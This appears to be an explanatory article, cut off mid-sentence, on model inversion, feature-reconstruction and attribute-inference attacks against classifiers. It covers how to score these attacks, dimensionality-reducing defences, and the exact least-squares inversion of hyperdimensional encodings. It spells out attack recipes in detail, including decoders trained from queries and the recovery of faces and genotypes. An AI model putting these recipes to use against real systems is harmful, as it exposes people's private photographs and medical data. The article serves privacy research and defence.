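# Model inversion and feature-reconstruction attacks on classifiers, and defences that reduce dimensionality

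## What a deployed classifier exposes and who can attack it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to a person's name or a patient's record to a diagnosis. Developers train it on examples, and users then submit new inputs. Both are often private. Model inversion and feature-reconstruction attacks use the classifier's outputs, or the numbers it computes along the way, to estimate what a user submitted or what the training examples of a class looked like. One family of defences shrinks the classifier's internal description of each input, on the theory that a smaller description gives an attacker less information.

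### From photograph to label

A classifier receives a greyscale face photograph of about 10,000 pixels as a list of that many numbers, x. The first and usually larger part of the network, the encoder, turns this list into a shorter one of, say, 512 numbers, called the representation, z = E(x). Other names for the representation are features, encoding, embedding and "smashed data". The last layer or layers, the classification head, turn the representation into one score per class, s = H(z), and the label is the class with the highest score. The classifier processes a row of medical data the same way, with age, weight and genotype in place of pixels. A very simple model may have no encoder and compute its output directly from the row.

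With an ordinary API, the user sends the photograph to the operator's server and gets back a label, often with the scores, while the representation stays on the server.

In split inference, the user's device runs the first layers of the classifier and sends the resulting representation to a server, which runs the rest. The usual reasons, according to *DRAG* (2025), are faster inference, lower power use on the device, and some privacy, since the raw photograph stays on the device. *Position Matters* (2026) studies a version in which the device runs the first k blocks of an image transformer and the cloud runs the others and returns the class scores. The cloud is "honest but curious", meaning that it computes everything correctly but also tries to rebuild the photograph from what it receives. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes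 a U-shaped variant in which the device also runs the final layers. This hides the output from the server, but the server still receives the representation.

Face recognition systems often use the encoder by itself. The operator stores each person's representation as a template at enrolment and compares a new representation with it at each later check. *LBFTI* (2026) lists a database leak, an insider breach and interception in transit as ways to steal a template. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) adopts an assumption from password security that everything the system stores permanently leaks at once, but the photographs it handles only briefly do not.

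| Deployment | Who sees the input | Who sees the representation | Who sees scores and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | user, operator | operator | operator; user gets the label, often the scores |
| Split inference | user's device | device, server | server, then device |
| U-shaped split inference | user's device | device, server | device |
| Stored templates | operator, briefly | operator, permanently | operator (match or no match) |

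The likely attacker and victim both differ from row to row. A customer of an API attacks people in the training set, a split-inference server attacks its own users, and someone who steals a template database attacks everyone enrolled in it. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, therefore recommends that a threat model name the caller, the data subject and the adversary separately. An attacker may well calibrate an attack on their own queries and then use it on somebody else's record.

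### Three things an attacker may want

Feature reconstruction recovers a particular input, such as a photograph a user submitted, from its observed representation or output. Model inversion recovers what the training data of a class looked like, and it needs only the trained model. Attribute inference fills in one unknown field of a person's record from the model's output and the other fields.

The literature does not reliably keep these apart. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), classes model inversion as a form of data reconstruction. It defines inversion as reconstructing class representatives, which it says resemble the training images in meaning but do not reproduce them. In the same taxonomy, attribute inference extracts a sensitive attribute of a training record from partial knowledge of that record. The glossary also ties data reconstruction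 to training data, although the body of the report refers more loosely to "other sensitive input data". So, read strictly, the glossary has no entry for the central worry in split inference, because the photograph a user sends to the server was never in the training set.

Other authors define these terms differently. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) agrees with NIST that inversion yields a generic picture of a class, and reserves "data reconstruction" for recovering specific examples. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy-enhancing technologies, treats the two terms as synonyms and includes attacks on intermediate representations. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) says inversion can target single samples, classes or whole distributions, and Oksuz and colleagues count attribute inference as partial inversion. A claim that a defence "resists model inversion" is therefore hard to interpret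 without knowing which of the three attacks it was tested against.

### A drug dose and forty faces

The first attack called model inversion was a case of attribute inference, against a model that predicted doses of warfarin, a drug against blood clots. The proper dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Medical researchers had published a linear regression that predicts a patient's stable dose from age, height, weight, race, other medication and the two genotypes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) fitted such a model to 2,644 patients and tried to infer patients' genotypes from their doses.

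Their attacker can run the model, knows the patient's actual dose and some background fields, and has two sorts of statistics that studies commonly publish: how frequent each value of each field is, and how large the model's errors tend to be. VKORC1 comes in three combinations. The attacker completes the patient's record with each in turn, runs the model forward, and checks how well the predicted dose agrees with the real one. Each candidate genotype v gets the weight

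weight(v) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · p_d(x_d)

where f(x) is the dose predicted for a completed record x, y is the dose the patient takes, π(y, f(x)) is the probability of a true dose y given that prediction, and each pᵢ is the frequency of one field's value. The sum runs over every way of filling in the remaining unknown fields while the genotype stays at v. The attacker guesses the v with the greatest weight. If the fields really were independent, no other guess from the same information would be wrong less often. They are not independent, and the authors concede that the method can do badly where the separate frequencies carry little information.

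Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype is correct 36 per cent of the time. The attack was correct up to 58 per cent of the time, about five percentage points below a model trained directly to predict the genotype. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the directly trained model did better than always guessing the most common genotype, which is correct 75 per cent of the time.

VKORC1 guesses were about three points more accurate for patients in the training set than for patients outside it. This difference is statistically significant but small compared with the attack's overall gain of 22 points. Most of the attack's success comes from a real link between gene and dose, which also holds for people whose data was not used for training. A defence that hides individual training records would not remove that part of the attack's success.

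Trying every candidate value works for a field with three values and is hopeless for a photograph. In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, replaced enumeration with search. Their attacker knows a person's name, which is one of the classifier's labels, and wants the face. The search starts from an all-zero image and lowers the cost

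c(x) = 1 − s_name(x)

where s_name(x) is the score the classifier gives to that name. At each step the attacker computes how the cost changes with every pixel and shifts the image slightly in the direction that reduces it, for at most 5,000 steps. The search stops early once progress stalls.

"Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures" reports an attack on three small classifiers trained on photographs of 40 people, seven photographs each. Online workers saw the recovered images and had to pick the person from five photographs or answer that the person was absent. For the simplest classifier, a softmax regression with no hidden layers, the workers were right 75 per cent of the time overall. When the target was among the five photographs, they picked out the right person up to 87 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the six answers would be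 right under 20 per cent of the time. The two classifiers with hidden layers gave fainter and blurrier faces.

This is model inversion in the strict sense, since the attack doesn't involve a particular photograph. It threatens privacy because each class is one person, so a typical member of the class looks like that person. A typical member of a class like "cat" would expose nobody. *Unknown-Aware Bilateral Dependency Optimization for Defending Against Model Inversion Attacks* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method works poorly on deep networks, where an unrestricted search over pixels produces unnatural images, and that later attackers restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce.

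### What each level of access is worth

An attacker may see only labels, labels and scores, or representations, or may have the model's weights. The usual terms, black-box, grey-box and white-box, are coarser. Under NIST's definitions, a black-box attacker can submit queries but knows almost nothing else, a white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Work on inversion mostly uses "white-box" for an attacker who has the weights but may never have seen the training data.

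Scores help an attacker because they change smoothly as the image changes. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate directly how each pixel affects the function that the face attack minimises. Without the weights, the attacker can estimate this by changing each pixel slightly and observing the score, which takes roughly two queries per pixel, or some 20,000 queries for a single step. Fredrikson and colleagues found that this worked well against their softmax model, and estimated that it would take 50 to 80 days per face against their other two models. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 was enough to spoil the black-box reconstruction, though they said they had not tried an attack adjusted to the rounding. Peng and colleagues report that other researchers have since carried out model inversion from labels alone, by moving a synthetic image step by step away from the boundary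 at which its label would change. Withholding scores therefore makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

Another experiment in the 2015 paper showed most clearly what white-box access adds. It used decision trees that users of a commercial service had trained on survey data and published, and the attacker tried to infer a respondent's answer to one sensitive question. An attacker who downloaded a tree, rather than only querying it, could also see how many training respondents had followed each path through it. On a survey about marital happiness, 39 per cent of the black-box attacker's "yes" guesses about watching pornography were correct, compared with all of those made using the path counts. However, the white-box attack found only 0.7 per cent of the true "yes" answers, or about twenty people in a survey of 16,127. The leak is therefore minor for the average respondent but could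 be serious for those twenty.

Oksuz and colleagues point out that papers use "black-box" both for a service that returns only a label and for one that explains each decision by returning its gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a small change in each input number. For a linear model, a single gradient reveals the entire weight vector. In one experiment the paper reviews, on a network that reads handwritten digits, an attacker without access to the weights needed 10 gradient queries to build a copy with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries.

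### Why queries are enough to train a decoder

A single leaked representation is a list of 512 numbers with no obvious meaning. To read it, an attacker needs a decoder, a function that maps representations back to inputs, and anyone who can put inputs of their own through the encoder can train one. The attacker collects public photographs x₁, x₂, … and submits each, recording the representation that comes back. That yields matched pairs (xᵢ, zᵢ), and a network D can then learn to go from the second member to the first by minimising

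average of ‖xᵢ − D(zᵢ)‖²

over all the pairs. Afterwards the attacker applies D to the victim's representation. *Guarding the Middle* (2026) writes down essentially this objective for a curious training server that knows the architecture of the clients' layers and holds data similar to theirs. Nothing in the recipe calls for the encoder's weights, or for any photograph of the victim. Nor must z be an internal vector; a list of scores can take its place, though it may carry less.

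The attacker needs public data that resemble the private data. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* compares using such data to the way password crackers study old leaks to learn what people tend to choose. Similar data are easy to find for faces but may not be for an unusual kind of medical scan. In that case, a test that gives the attacker a perfectly matched dataset will overstate the danger.

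*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) shows that an attacker may have to train only a three-layer network to reconstruct faces. The attacker holds a stolen template and can query the system's encoder. They run public portraits through both that encoder and an openly available one, then train the network to translate the first encoder's vectors into the second's. A public image generator can already draw faces from the second encoder's vectors. Han, Li and Denzler tested the attack on 1,000 images of people absent from the training portraits. They used four other face recognition models to check whether each drawn face matched the right person, with thresholds that let a stranger pass 1 per cent of the time. Against one standard encoder, 84 per cent of the faces matched on average, compared with 7.5 per cent without the translation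 step. Against four encoders designed to protect privacy, the best version of the attack averaged between 68 and 84 per cent.

These figures measure only identity. A recognition model can match a generated face to the right person even if the lighting, expression and background are wrong, so the figures are not evidence that the attacker recovered the original photograph.

A defender has more access than most attackers and can use it to audit the system. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) inverts each transmitted vector twice, first with full white-box access, as a defender could in an audit, and then as a server that holds only auxiliary data. According to NIST, the stronger white-box test shows how the system performs against a worst-case adversary.

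### Variance, principal components and rank

The geometry behind defences that reduce dimensionality can be shown in two dimensions. Suppose each representation holds two numbers, so each input is a point and a thousand inputs form a cloud. The cloud is two-dimensional because it takes two coordinates to locate a point. The variance of a coordinate is the average squared distance of the points from their mean along that axis. If both coordinates have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, they tend to rise and fall together, and the cloud is elongated along the diagonal.

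The two coordinates vary equally, so neither looks dispensable on its own. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the variance is 5 + 4 = 9 along the cigar and 5 − 4 = 1 across it, which still totals 10. These two directions are the principal components of the cloud. The first is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance among the directions at right angles to those before it. Positions along them are uncorrelated. A defender who keeps only the first component projects every point onto the long axis, with an average squared error of 1 out of a total variance of 10. With 512 coordinates the procedure is the same, and the defender can drop hundreds of components. A cruder method keeps the original axes and sets to zero the low-variance dimensions, meaning the coordinates that hardly change from one input to another, so it would remove nothing from the cigar.

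Unlike variance, which is a property of data, the rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions in its output. The map that sends (a, b) to (a + b, 2a + 2b) has rank 1, because the second output is always twice the first. It sends (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) all to (4, 8), so no decoder can tell from (4, 8) which of them was the input. An attacker can only rely on a prior, meaning knowledge of which inputs were plausible beforehand. A low-rank head deliberately discards information in this way by making the classifier's scores depend on a small number of directions.

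Neither quantity depends on the labels. If the two classes lie on opposite sides of the cigar's long axis, only the thin direction distinguishes them. A defender who drops that direction keeps 90 per cent of the variance, but the classifier can no longer separate the classes.

The defence rests on the hope that, in real representations, the class depends on a few directions and the private detail is spread over many others. Simple arithmetic gives this some support. A linear head that computes ten scores from 512 numbers responds to at most ten directions, so the representation can change along at least 502 others without changing any score. Those directions may hold information about pose, lighting or background that the head does not use but that would help someone reconstruct the photograph. *InfoDecom* (2025) starts from the same idea when it separates a transmitted representation into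 task-relevant and task-irrelevant information, and Peng and colleagues describe a bottleneck, a deliberate restriction inside the network that blocks information the task does not need. The hope is weakest when the task depends on the private information itself. A warfarin model has to respond to VKORC1 to get the dose right, and a face recogniser needs the directions that distinguish one person from another.

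## Measuring what a reconstruction gives away

A reconstruction can show the right person with inaccurate pixels, or score well on pixel accuracy without showing the right person, so the choice of measure often determines whether a defence looks successful. In *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found no consensus among researchers on how to score reconstructions. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) recommends reporting several measures together because no single one establishes that an inversion worked.

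### Errors in pixels

Mean squared error (MSE) compares an original x with its reconstruction x̂ pixel by pixel:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where n is the number of pixels. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an MSE of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1 per pixel. That may be impressive or worthless. Passport photographs all have much the same framing, and an attacker who has learned nothing might come that close by submitting the average face every time.

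Normalised error divides the MSE, averaged over many inputs, by the variance of the data. A perfect reconstruction scores 0. Always guessing the average scores exactly 1, which is the null baseline, the score an attacker can get without seeing any representation.

Because every attacker can fall back on that guess, a score well above 1 means that the decoder is broken, and it is no evidence that the defence blocked anything. Suppose a decoder's outputs have a correlation of 0.8 with the true values but twice their spread. With the true variance set to 1, the error is 1 + 2² − 2 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.8, which looks like a triumph for the defence. If the attacker shrinks the outputs towards the mean by a factor of 0.4, the error falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. (A score of 1.02 is less suspicious, since the attacker's average may come from slightly different data.)

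Papers do not all use the same null. *Decoy* (2026), which tests attacks on time series, divides the attacker's error by the error of guessing the midpoint of the range. The mean is never a worse constant guess than the midpoint, and for skewed data it is much better, so an attacker could score below 1 just by guessing the mean. *Decoy* reports scores of about 0.67 for two existing protection methods and 0.61 for a third, and calls the leakage substantial, but some of it may only reflect the poor null.

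Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts squared error on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE) decibels

where M is the largest possible pixel value. With M = 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and an MSE of 0.1 gives 10, so a fall of 10 decibels is a tenfold rise in squared error. The null baseline sits at 10 · log₁₀(M² / variance), which differs from one dataset to the next, and papers that report only PSNR leave the reader to guess it. *Model Inversion Attacks* lists a defence that raised the inversion error on a set of face photographs from 0.0114 to 0.0448. If these are squared errors, the attacker lost about 6 decibels. Without the variance of the photographs, a reader can't tell whether 0.0448 is close to the null or still far below it.

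All these measures average over the whole image, but an attacker may need very little of it to learn the secret. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) shows attacks on handwritten digits at different amounts of leaked information. At 8 bits, the pixel-error score averaged 0.85 and most of the six sample digits came out wrong. At 30 bits, the score was still 0.65 but all six digits were right, so a defender who treated 0.65 as mostly safe would fail to hide which digit the person wrote. Further leakage barely lowered the score, because the attack blends images from its own collection, none of which closely matches the victim's handwriting.

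Structural similarity (SSIM) tries to follow human perception more closely. It compares small windows of the two images and averages the results:

SSIM = [(2μμ̂ + c₁) / (μ² + μ̂² + c₁)] × [(2κ + c₂) / (σ² + σ̂² + c₂)]

Here μ and μ̂ are the average brightness of the window in the original and the reconstruction, σ² and σ̂² are the variances, κ is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The left-hand factor compares brightness, and the right-hand factor compares contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1. SSIM drops if the face shifts by a few pixels, even though the face is still recognisable. An average face can score well above 0, because aligned faces have their eyes and mouths in the same places. SSIM therefore also needs a null, which is the score of the average image.

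### One reconstruction, two verdicts

Suppose an attacker recovers a photograph perfectly except that every pixel is 0.2 too bright. The MSE is 0.04 and the PSNR is 14 decibels. If the variance of the data is also 0.04, the normalised error is 1, the same as for guessing the average face.

A window with average brightness 0.4 in the original therefore has average brightness 0.6 in the reconstruction. The pattern factor of SSIM is 1, since adding a constant changes neither variance nor covariance. The brightness factor is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.92, ignoring the small constants, so SSIM is also 0.92. The defence passes on normalised error but fails badly on SSIM, and anyone who knows the person in the photograph would still recognise them.

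### Scoring identity instead of pixels

Comparing images with a face-recognition model F avoids the brightness problem. The tester computes the distance ‖F(x) − F(x̂)‖ between the representations of the original and the reconstruction, and declares a match if it is below a threshold, as Han and colleagues did. For model inversion there may be no single original, so testers often average the distance to the K nearest real photographs. The measure covers only identity, and it is unreliable if the attacker used F or a closely related model to guide the search.

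Attack accuracy is the usual headline number for model inversion:

attack accuracy = reconstructions that a scoring classifier assigns to the target / all reconstructions

The scoring classifier is a separate network that researchers normally train on the same private photographs, and for the same task, as the classifier under attack. Wen and colleagues want measures to reward variety, but attack accuracy ignores it, so an attacker who submits one good image a hundred times scores 100 per cent. More seriously, the scoring classifier may accept images that look nothing like the target.

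An image can get a high score from the classifier under attack by resembling the person, or by containing patterns that the classifier associates with the person's name but that mean nothing to a human viewer. A second classifier used to score the reconstructions tends to respond to the same patterns if it learned the same task from the same photographs.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, measured how often this happens in 27 set-ups from earlier work. They used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts images, to judge whether each reconstructed face showed the same person as four real photographs of the target. On pairs of real photographs, it classified as matches 94 per cent of those showing the same person and 4 per cent of those showing different people.

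The table gives some of the results. PPA, IF-GMI, PLG-MI and KED-MI are published attacks that search among the images a generator can produce. The second-to-last column gives the share of images rejected by the judge that the scoring classifier counted as hits, and the last column gives the same share for images the judge accepted.

| Attack | Attack accuracy, scoring classifier | Attack accuracy, judge | Rejected by judge, counted as hits | Accepted by judge, counted as hits |
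|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA on ResNet18 | 91% | 28% | 90% | 95% |
| PLG-MI on VGG16, generator trained on similar faces | 99% | 74% | 99% | 98% |
| KED-MI on VGG16, generator trained on other faces | 42% | 38% | 41% | 44% |
| IF-GMI on ResNet18, generator trained on artworks | 73% | 2% | 72% | 91% |

In the 23 set-ups without a defence, the scoring classifier accepted between 41 and 99 per cent of the images that the judge had rejected. The share of hits that are false is a different number, about 71 per cent for PPA on ResNet18. In the first three rows, the last two columns are nearly equal, so the scoring classifier hardly distinguishes a likeness from a failure. This seems more damaging than the inflated totals. For KED-MI, the two accuracies roughly agree only because false hits and missed hits cancel out.

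The artwork row shows the opposite result from the brightened photograph. Out of every 1,000 images, the scoring classifier accepts 725 and the judge accepts about 16. The judge may be too strict with faces that look painted, which could explain some of this gap, but to explain all of it the judge would have to wrongly reject about 700 of every 1,000 images.

The judge makes mistakes. Ho and colleagues had four people look at each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. The judge accepted 95 per cent of the images that people accepted, but also 23 per cent of those they rejected. In another comparison with human judgement, the false-positive rate was 15 per cent for the judge and 44 per cent for the scoring classifier. The scoring classifier's error is therefore large, though smaller than the rates near 99 per cent suggest.

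The scoring classifier's errors can reverse the ranking of defences. One defence trains only the later layers on private photographs and keeps the earlier layers as they were trained on public data. On a ResNet101, it cut attack accuracy from 85 to 34 per cent according to the scoring classifier, but only from 29 to 25 per cent according to the judge. Two defences that remove some of the network's skip connections (shortcuts between layers) seemed weaker than this one according to the scoring classifier, with attack accuracy at 43 per cent for each, but stronger according to the judge, at 18 and 19 per cent. The scoring classifier can also miss real leaks. With a defence that alters the training labels, it rejected 69 per cent of the images that the judge accepted.

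### Attribute inference and the imputation baseline

For attribute inference, the equivalent of guessing the average is filling in the missing field without the model, which statisticians call imputation. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives the example of an attack that predicts sex with 98 per cent accuracy. If the targets are all construction workers and 98 per cent of construction workers are men, the attack has revealed nothing about any individual.

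Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested whether published attacks beat the imputation baseline. They trained one neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict a patient's surgical procedure, and another on 50,000 US census records to predict high income. For 10,000 people in each training set, the attacker knew every field except ethnicity (hospital) or race (census), and had to pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic (28 per cent of the hospital records) or Asian (6 per cent of the census records). The imputer was a separate network trained on 50, 500 or 5,000 other records, without access to the model under attack.

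The black-box attack used the model's confidence in the correct class. Alone, it was right 28 per cent of the time on the hospital data, no better than picking patients at random. The white-box attack, which Jayaraman and Evans devised, used the ten neurons whose activity correlated best with the sensitive value. The table shows how many of the 100 hospital guesses were right when the attacker combined each signal with imputation.

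| Records the attacker holds | Imputation alone | With black-box access | With white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

An attacker with plenty of similar data gains almost nothing from the model, while one with little data gains a good deal from its weights. Most of the black-box gains are within the margin of error. The difference looks larger in the census results, where, with 500 records, imputation got 25 right and the white-box combination got 85. But imputation got 55 right with only 50 records, and a sensible method should not get worse with ten times the data, so a badly trained baseline probably explains part of the gap at 500 records.

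The white-box attack seems to rely on general patterns in the population rather than individual records. When Jayaraman and Evans removed the roughly 39 most exposed hospital patients from the training data and retrained the model, about 23 of them remained exposed. A patient can't prevent this kind of inference by withholding their record.

Researchers disagree about whether an inference drawn from population patterns counts as a privacy loss. Francis and Wagner argue that it doesn't. They say a dataset can't violate the privacy of people who are not in it, so the right baseline is the best prediction from everyone else's original data. They conclude that Fredrikson and colleagues were wrong to call the warfarin model vulnerable, since the attack worked almost as well on patients outside the training set. Jayaraman and Evans accept this when the population's patterns are already public.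 Otherwise, they argue, releasing the model gives the attacker new information, and it matters little to the person harmed whether that information came from their own record. Their objection looks stronger for a hospital whose data nobody else has than for anything a census bureau publishes.

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, object that the imputation baseline is set too high, because real attackers rarely have data that match the training set. On the Adult census dataset, two black-box attacks reached 70 and 71 per cent accuracy, while imputation reached 74 per cent with matching data and 65 per cent with mismatched data. When the attacker could pick the most exposed tenth of the records, both attacks and imputation with matching data rose to 82 per cent, while imputation with mismatched data stayed at 65 per cent. The attacks beat imputation with matching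 data on a newer census dataset, but the experimenters had set the strength of the link between the secret and the output separately for each group in that dataset. The fairest baseline is probably an imputer with exactly the same data as the attacker.

Another answer is to remove the correlation. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) randomises the target's secret field before the release, so that nobody can beat chance without using the release. *DeSIA* (2025) does the same for published statistics. This isolates what a person's own record reveals, but by design it leaves out the population patterns that worry Jayaraman and Evans.

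Overall accuracy also hides attacks like the one on the marital-happiness survey, which was right about a few people and useless for the rest. Francis and Wagner therefore score precision (the share of guesses that are right) together with recall (the share of the population the attacker can make such guesses about). Using this scoring and a stronger baseline, they classed as risky over a quarter of the attacks rated safe under the earlier method.

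### What European regulators ask

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer has good reason to claim that a trained model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, explains how to judge such claims in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone will extract personal data about the training subjects directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or not. The assessment covers all means "reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, and takes into account their cost and the available technology.

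The EDPB's opinion sets no numerical threshold and prescribes no metric. But the likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a high average reconstruction error isn't enough if a few people remain exposed. Authorities should also consider direct access to the model, and may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can reach. The EDPB lists attribute inference, model inversion and reconstruction among the attacks to test, and says that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. The developer's file should ideally include metrics for re-identification risk, the test results, and who ran the tests, when and how.

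Like NIST's glossary, this test concerns training data and leaves out the photographs that users send in split inference.

The Board's work programme for 2024–2025 included new guidelines on anonymisation. The opinion refers authorities to guidance from 2014, under which data may count as anonymous if nobody can single out a person, link records or infer information about someone. Francis and Wagner point out that the 2014 guidance doesn't define how much inference is too much, which leaves the choice of baseline to the developer and the regulator.

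## Recovering inputs from linear and hyperdimensional encodings

Hyperdimensional computing is a classification method whose encoder needs only random vectors, multiplication and addition. Engineers favour it for wearables and factory sensors because it takes little computing power. In split inference, the device encodes each input and sends the resulting hypervector, a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers, to a server that picks the class. An attacker who knows the random vectors can invert the encoding with algebra, without training a decoder.

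### From features to hypervector to class

Take an input with d features, such as the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). For every feature k the designer draws a random base vector B_k with D entries, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and never changes it. The encoder multiplies each base vector by the value of its feature and adds up the results:

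H = v₁B₁ + v₂B₂ + … + v_d B_d

Two random base vectors are almost at right angles. Their entries agree in about half the positions, so the dot product B_k · B_m (the sum of the products of corresponding entries) is small compared with B_k · B_k, which equals D.

Training adds up the hypervectors of each class to make a class vector C. To classify a new input, the server computes its cosine similarity with each class vector,

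similarity = (H · C) / (‖H‖ ‖C‖)

and picks the highest. Many systems then retrain. They run the training examples through the classifier again, and after each mistake they add the hypervector to the correct class vector and subtract it from the wrong one. Khaleghi, Imani and Rosing (2020), in *Prive-HD*, report about 93 per cent accuracy for such a classifier on recordings of spoken letters. They also point out that it has essentially no privacy, because the encoder is so easy to reverse.

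### Averaging out the other pixels

To recover pixel m, their attacker multiplies every entry of H by the matching entry of B_m and averages over the D entries:

v̂_m = (H · B_m) / D = v_m + Σ v_k (B_k · B_m) / D

where the sum runs over all the other pixels. The pixel itself comes back exactly, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. The rest is crosstalk. Each (B_k · B_m)/D is the average of D fair coin tosses worth +1 or −1, so it has mean 0 and variance 1/D. The tosses for different pixels are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

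variance of the crosstalk = (sum of the squares of the other pixels) / D

Suppose the 784 pixels have a mean square of 0.1, which is roughly right for handwritten digits. Their squares then sum to about 78, so with D = 10,000 the reconstruction error has a variance of 0.0078 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of that size leaves the digit plainly legible. The PSNR is about 21 decibels, and Khaleghi, Imani and Rosing report 23.6 for their example. An attacker can do a little better by raising estimates below 0 to 0 and lowering those above 1 to 1, which roughly halves the squared error on black pixels.

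Designers make hypervectors long so that the base vectors interfere less with each other, but the formula implies that this also makes the averaging decoder more accurate.

The attacker recovers the encoder's inputs. In the speech and face datasets that Khaleghi, Imani and Rosing used, the inputs were features that other software had already extracted, so the attacker would still have to reconstruct the recording or photograph from those features.

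### Solving for all the pixels at once

Crosstalk looks like noise, but the attacker knows every base vector and therefore knows exactly how strongly each pixel interferes with every other. Take two features and four dimensions, with B₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1) and B₂ = (1, 1, 1, −1). The values v₁ = 0.5 and v₂ = 0.25 give H = (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25). Averaging returns 0.625 and 0.5, both wrong, because the base vectors overlap by (B₁ · B₂)/4 = 0.5. But the attacker can write down how these wrong answers arose:

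v₁ + 0.5 v₂ = 0.625

0.5 v₁ + v₂ = 0.5

The only solution is v₁ = 0.5 and v₂ = 0.25.

The general version is least squares. If B is the matrix with the base vectors as its columns, then H = Bv and

v̂ = (BᵀB)⁻¹ Bᵀ H = v

with no error at all, provided that the base vectors are linearly independent. That requires D to be at least d, and random vectors almost always satisfy it once D is comfortably larger. Khaleghi, Yu and colleagues, in *Private and Efficient Learning with Hyperdimensional Computing*, compared the two decoders on five datasets. The averaging decoder had a typical error of 0.09 and least squares had practically none. On the digits, least squares reached an average PSNR of about 250 decibels, where all that remains is rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. Decoding one digit took about 0.02 milliseconds.

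A hypervector of 10,000 entries therefore gives the attacker more than twelve times as many equations as needed. If the device sent only 1,000 of the entries, at full precision, the attacker could still recover all 784 pixels. With fewer than 784 entries, the equations no longer determine the image. With 500, the image could change in 284 independent directions without changing anything the attacker sees, so the attacker needs a prior to estimate the missing information. Exact recovery also fails if the device rounds the entries, for instance by sending only their signs.

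Some encoders are harder to invert because they look values up instead of multiplying by them. They use a level vector for each of a limited number of brightness levels. Each level vector differs from the one before in a few entries, so similar brightnesses have similar vectors, while the vectors for black and white are nearly orthogonal. The encoder multiplies each pixel's level vector, entry by entry, by the pixel's base vector and sums the products to get the encoding H. A variant has no base vectors and instead rotates the level vector of pixel k by k places. To decode a pixel, the attacker multiplies H by the pixel's base vector (or rotates H back) and finds the level vector that best matches the result.

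Khaleghi, Yu and colleagues found average errors of 0.164 for the version with base vectors and 0.126 for the version with rotation. The largest error was 0.23, on the digits, which were still recognisable. Crosstalk is heavier here because a black pixel, which adds nothing to H in the linear encoder, now adds a full vector of plus and minus ones. For the digits in the example above, this increases the variance tenfold. On a dataset with only 27 features per record, there was little crosstalk and the error fell below 0.02. The larger errors are weak evidence of protection, because this decoder recovers one feature at a time, as averaging does, and a decoder that solved for all the features together might do better.

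### Cosine encoders

A cosine encoder passes each sum through a function that has no unique inverse. Jalil Piran, Errahmouni Barkam and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Differential Privacy-Hyperdimensional Computing for Balancing Privacy and Transparency in Additive Manufacturing*, use one in DP-HD, a classifier that sorts camera images of metal 3D printing into eight classes. The secrets here are a manufacturer's part designs and machine settings. Entry i of the hypervector is

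h_i = cos(F · B_i + u_i)

where F is the list of pixels, B_i is a list of random numbers, one per pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_b, and u_i is a random offset.

An attacker who sees h_i = 0.5 knows only that the angle was 60 degrees, 300, 420, or another angle with the same cosine, because the cosine repeats every 360 degrees and takes almost every value twice within each period. If the attacker picks the wrong angle, the linear equation for F is wrong too. Jalil Piran and colleagues assert without proof that recovering F is infeasible when the angles spread widely, because the number of entries required grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

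Before the offset is added, the angles have a standard deviation of σ_b‖F‖, where ‖F‖ is about 8.9 for the digit image above. About 8 per cent of the angles would fall outside a single period centred on zero if σ_b were 0.2, and about 72 per cent if it were 1.

The designer can't simply choose a large σ_b, because the classifier needs similar images to have similar hypervectors. The expected similarity between the hypervectors of two images F and F′ is about

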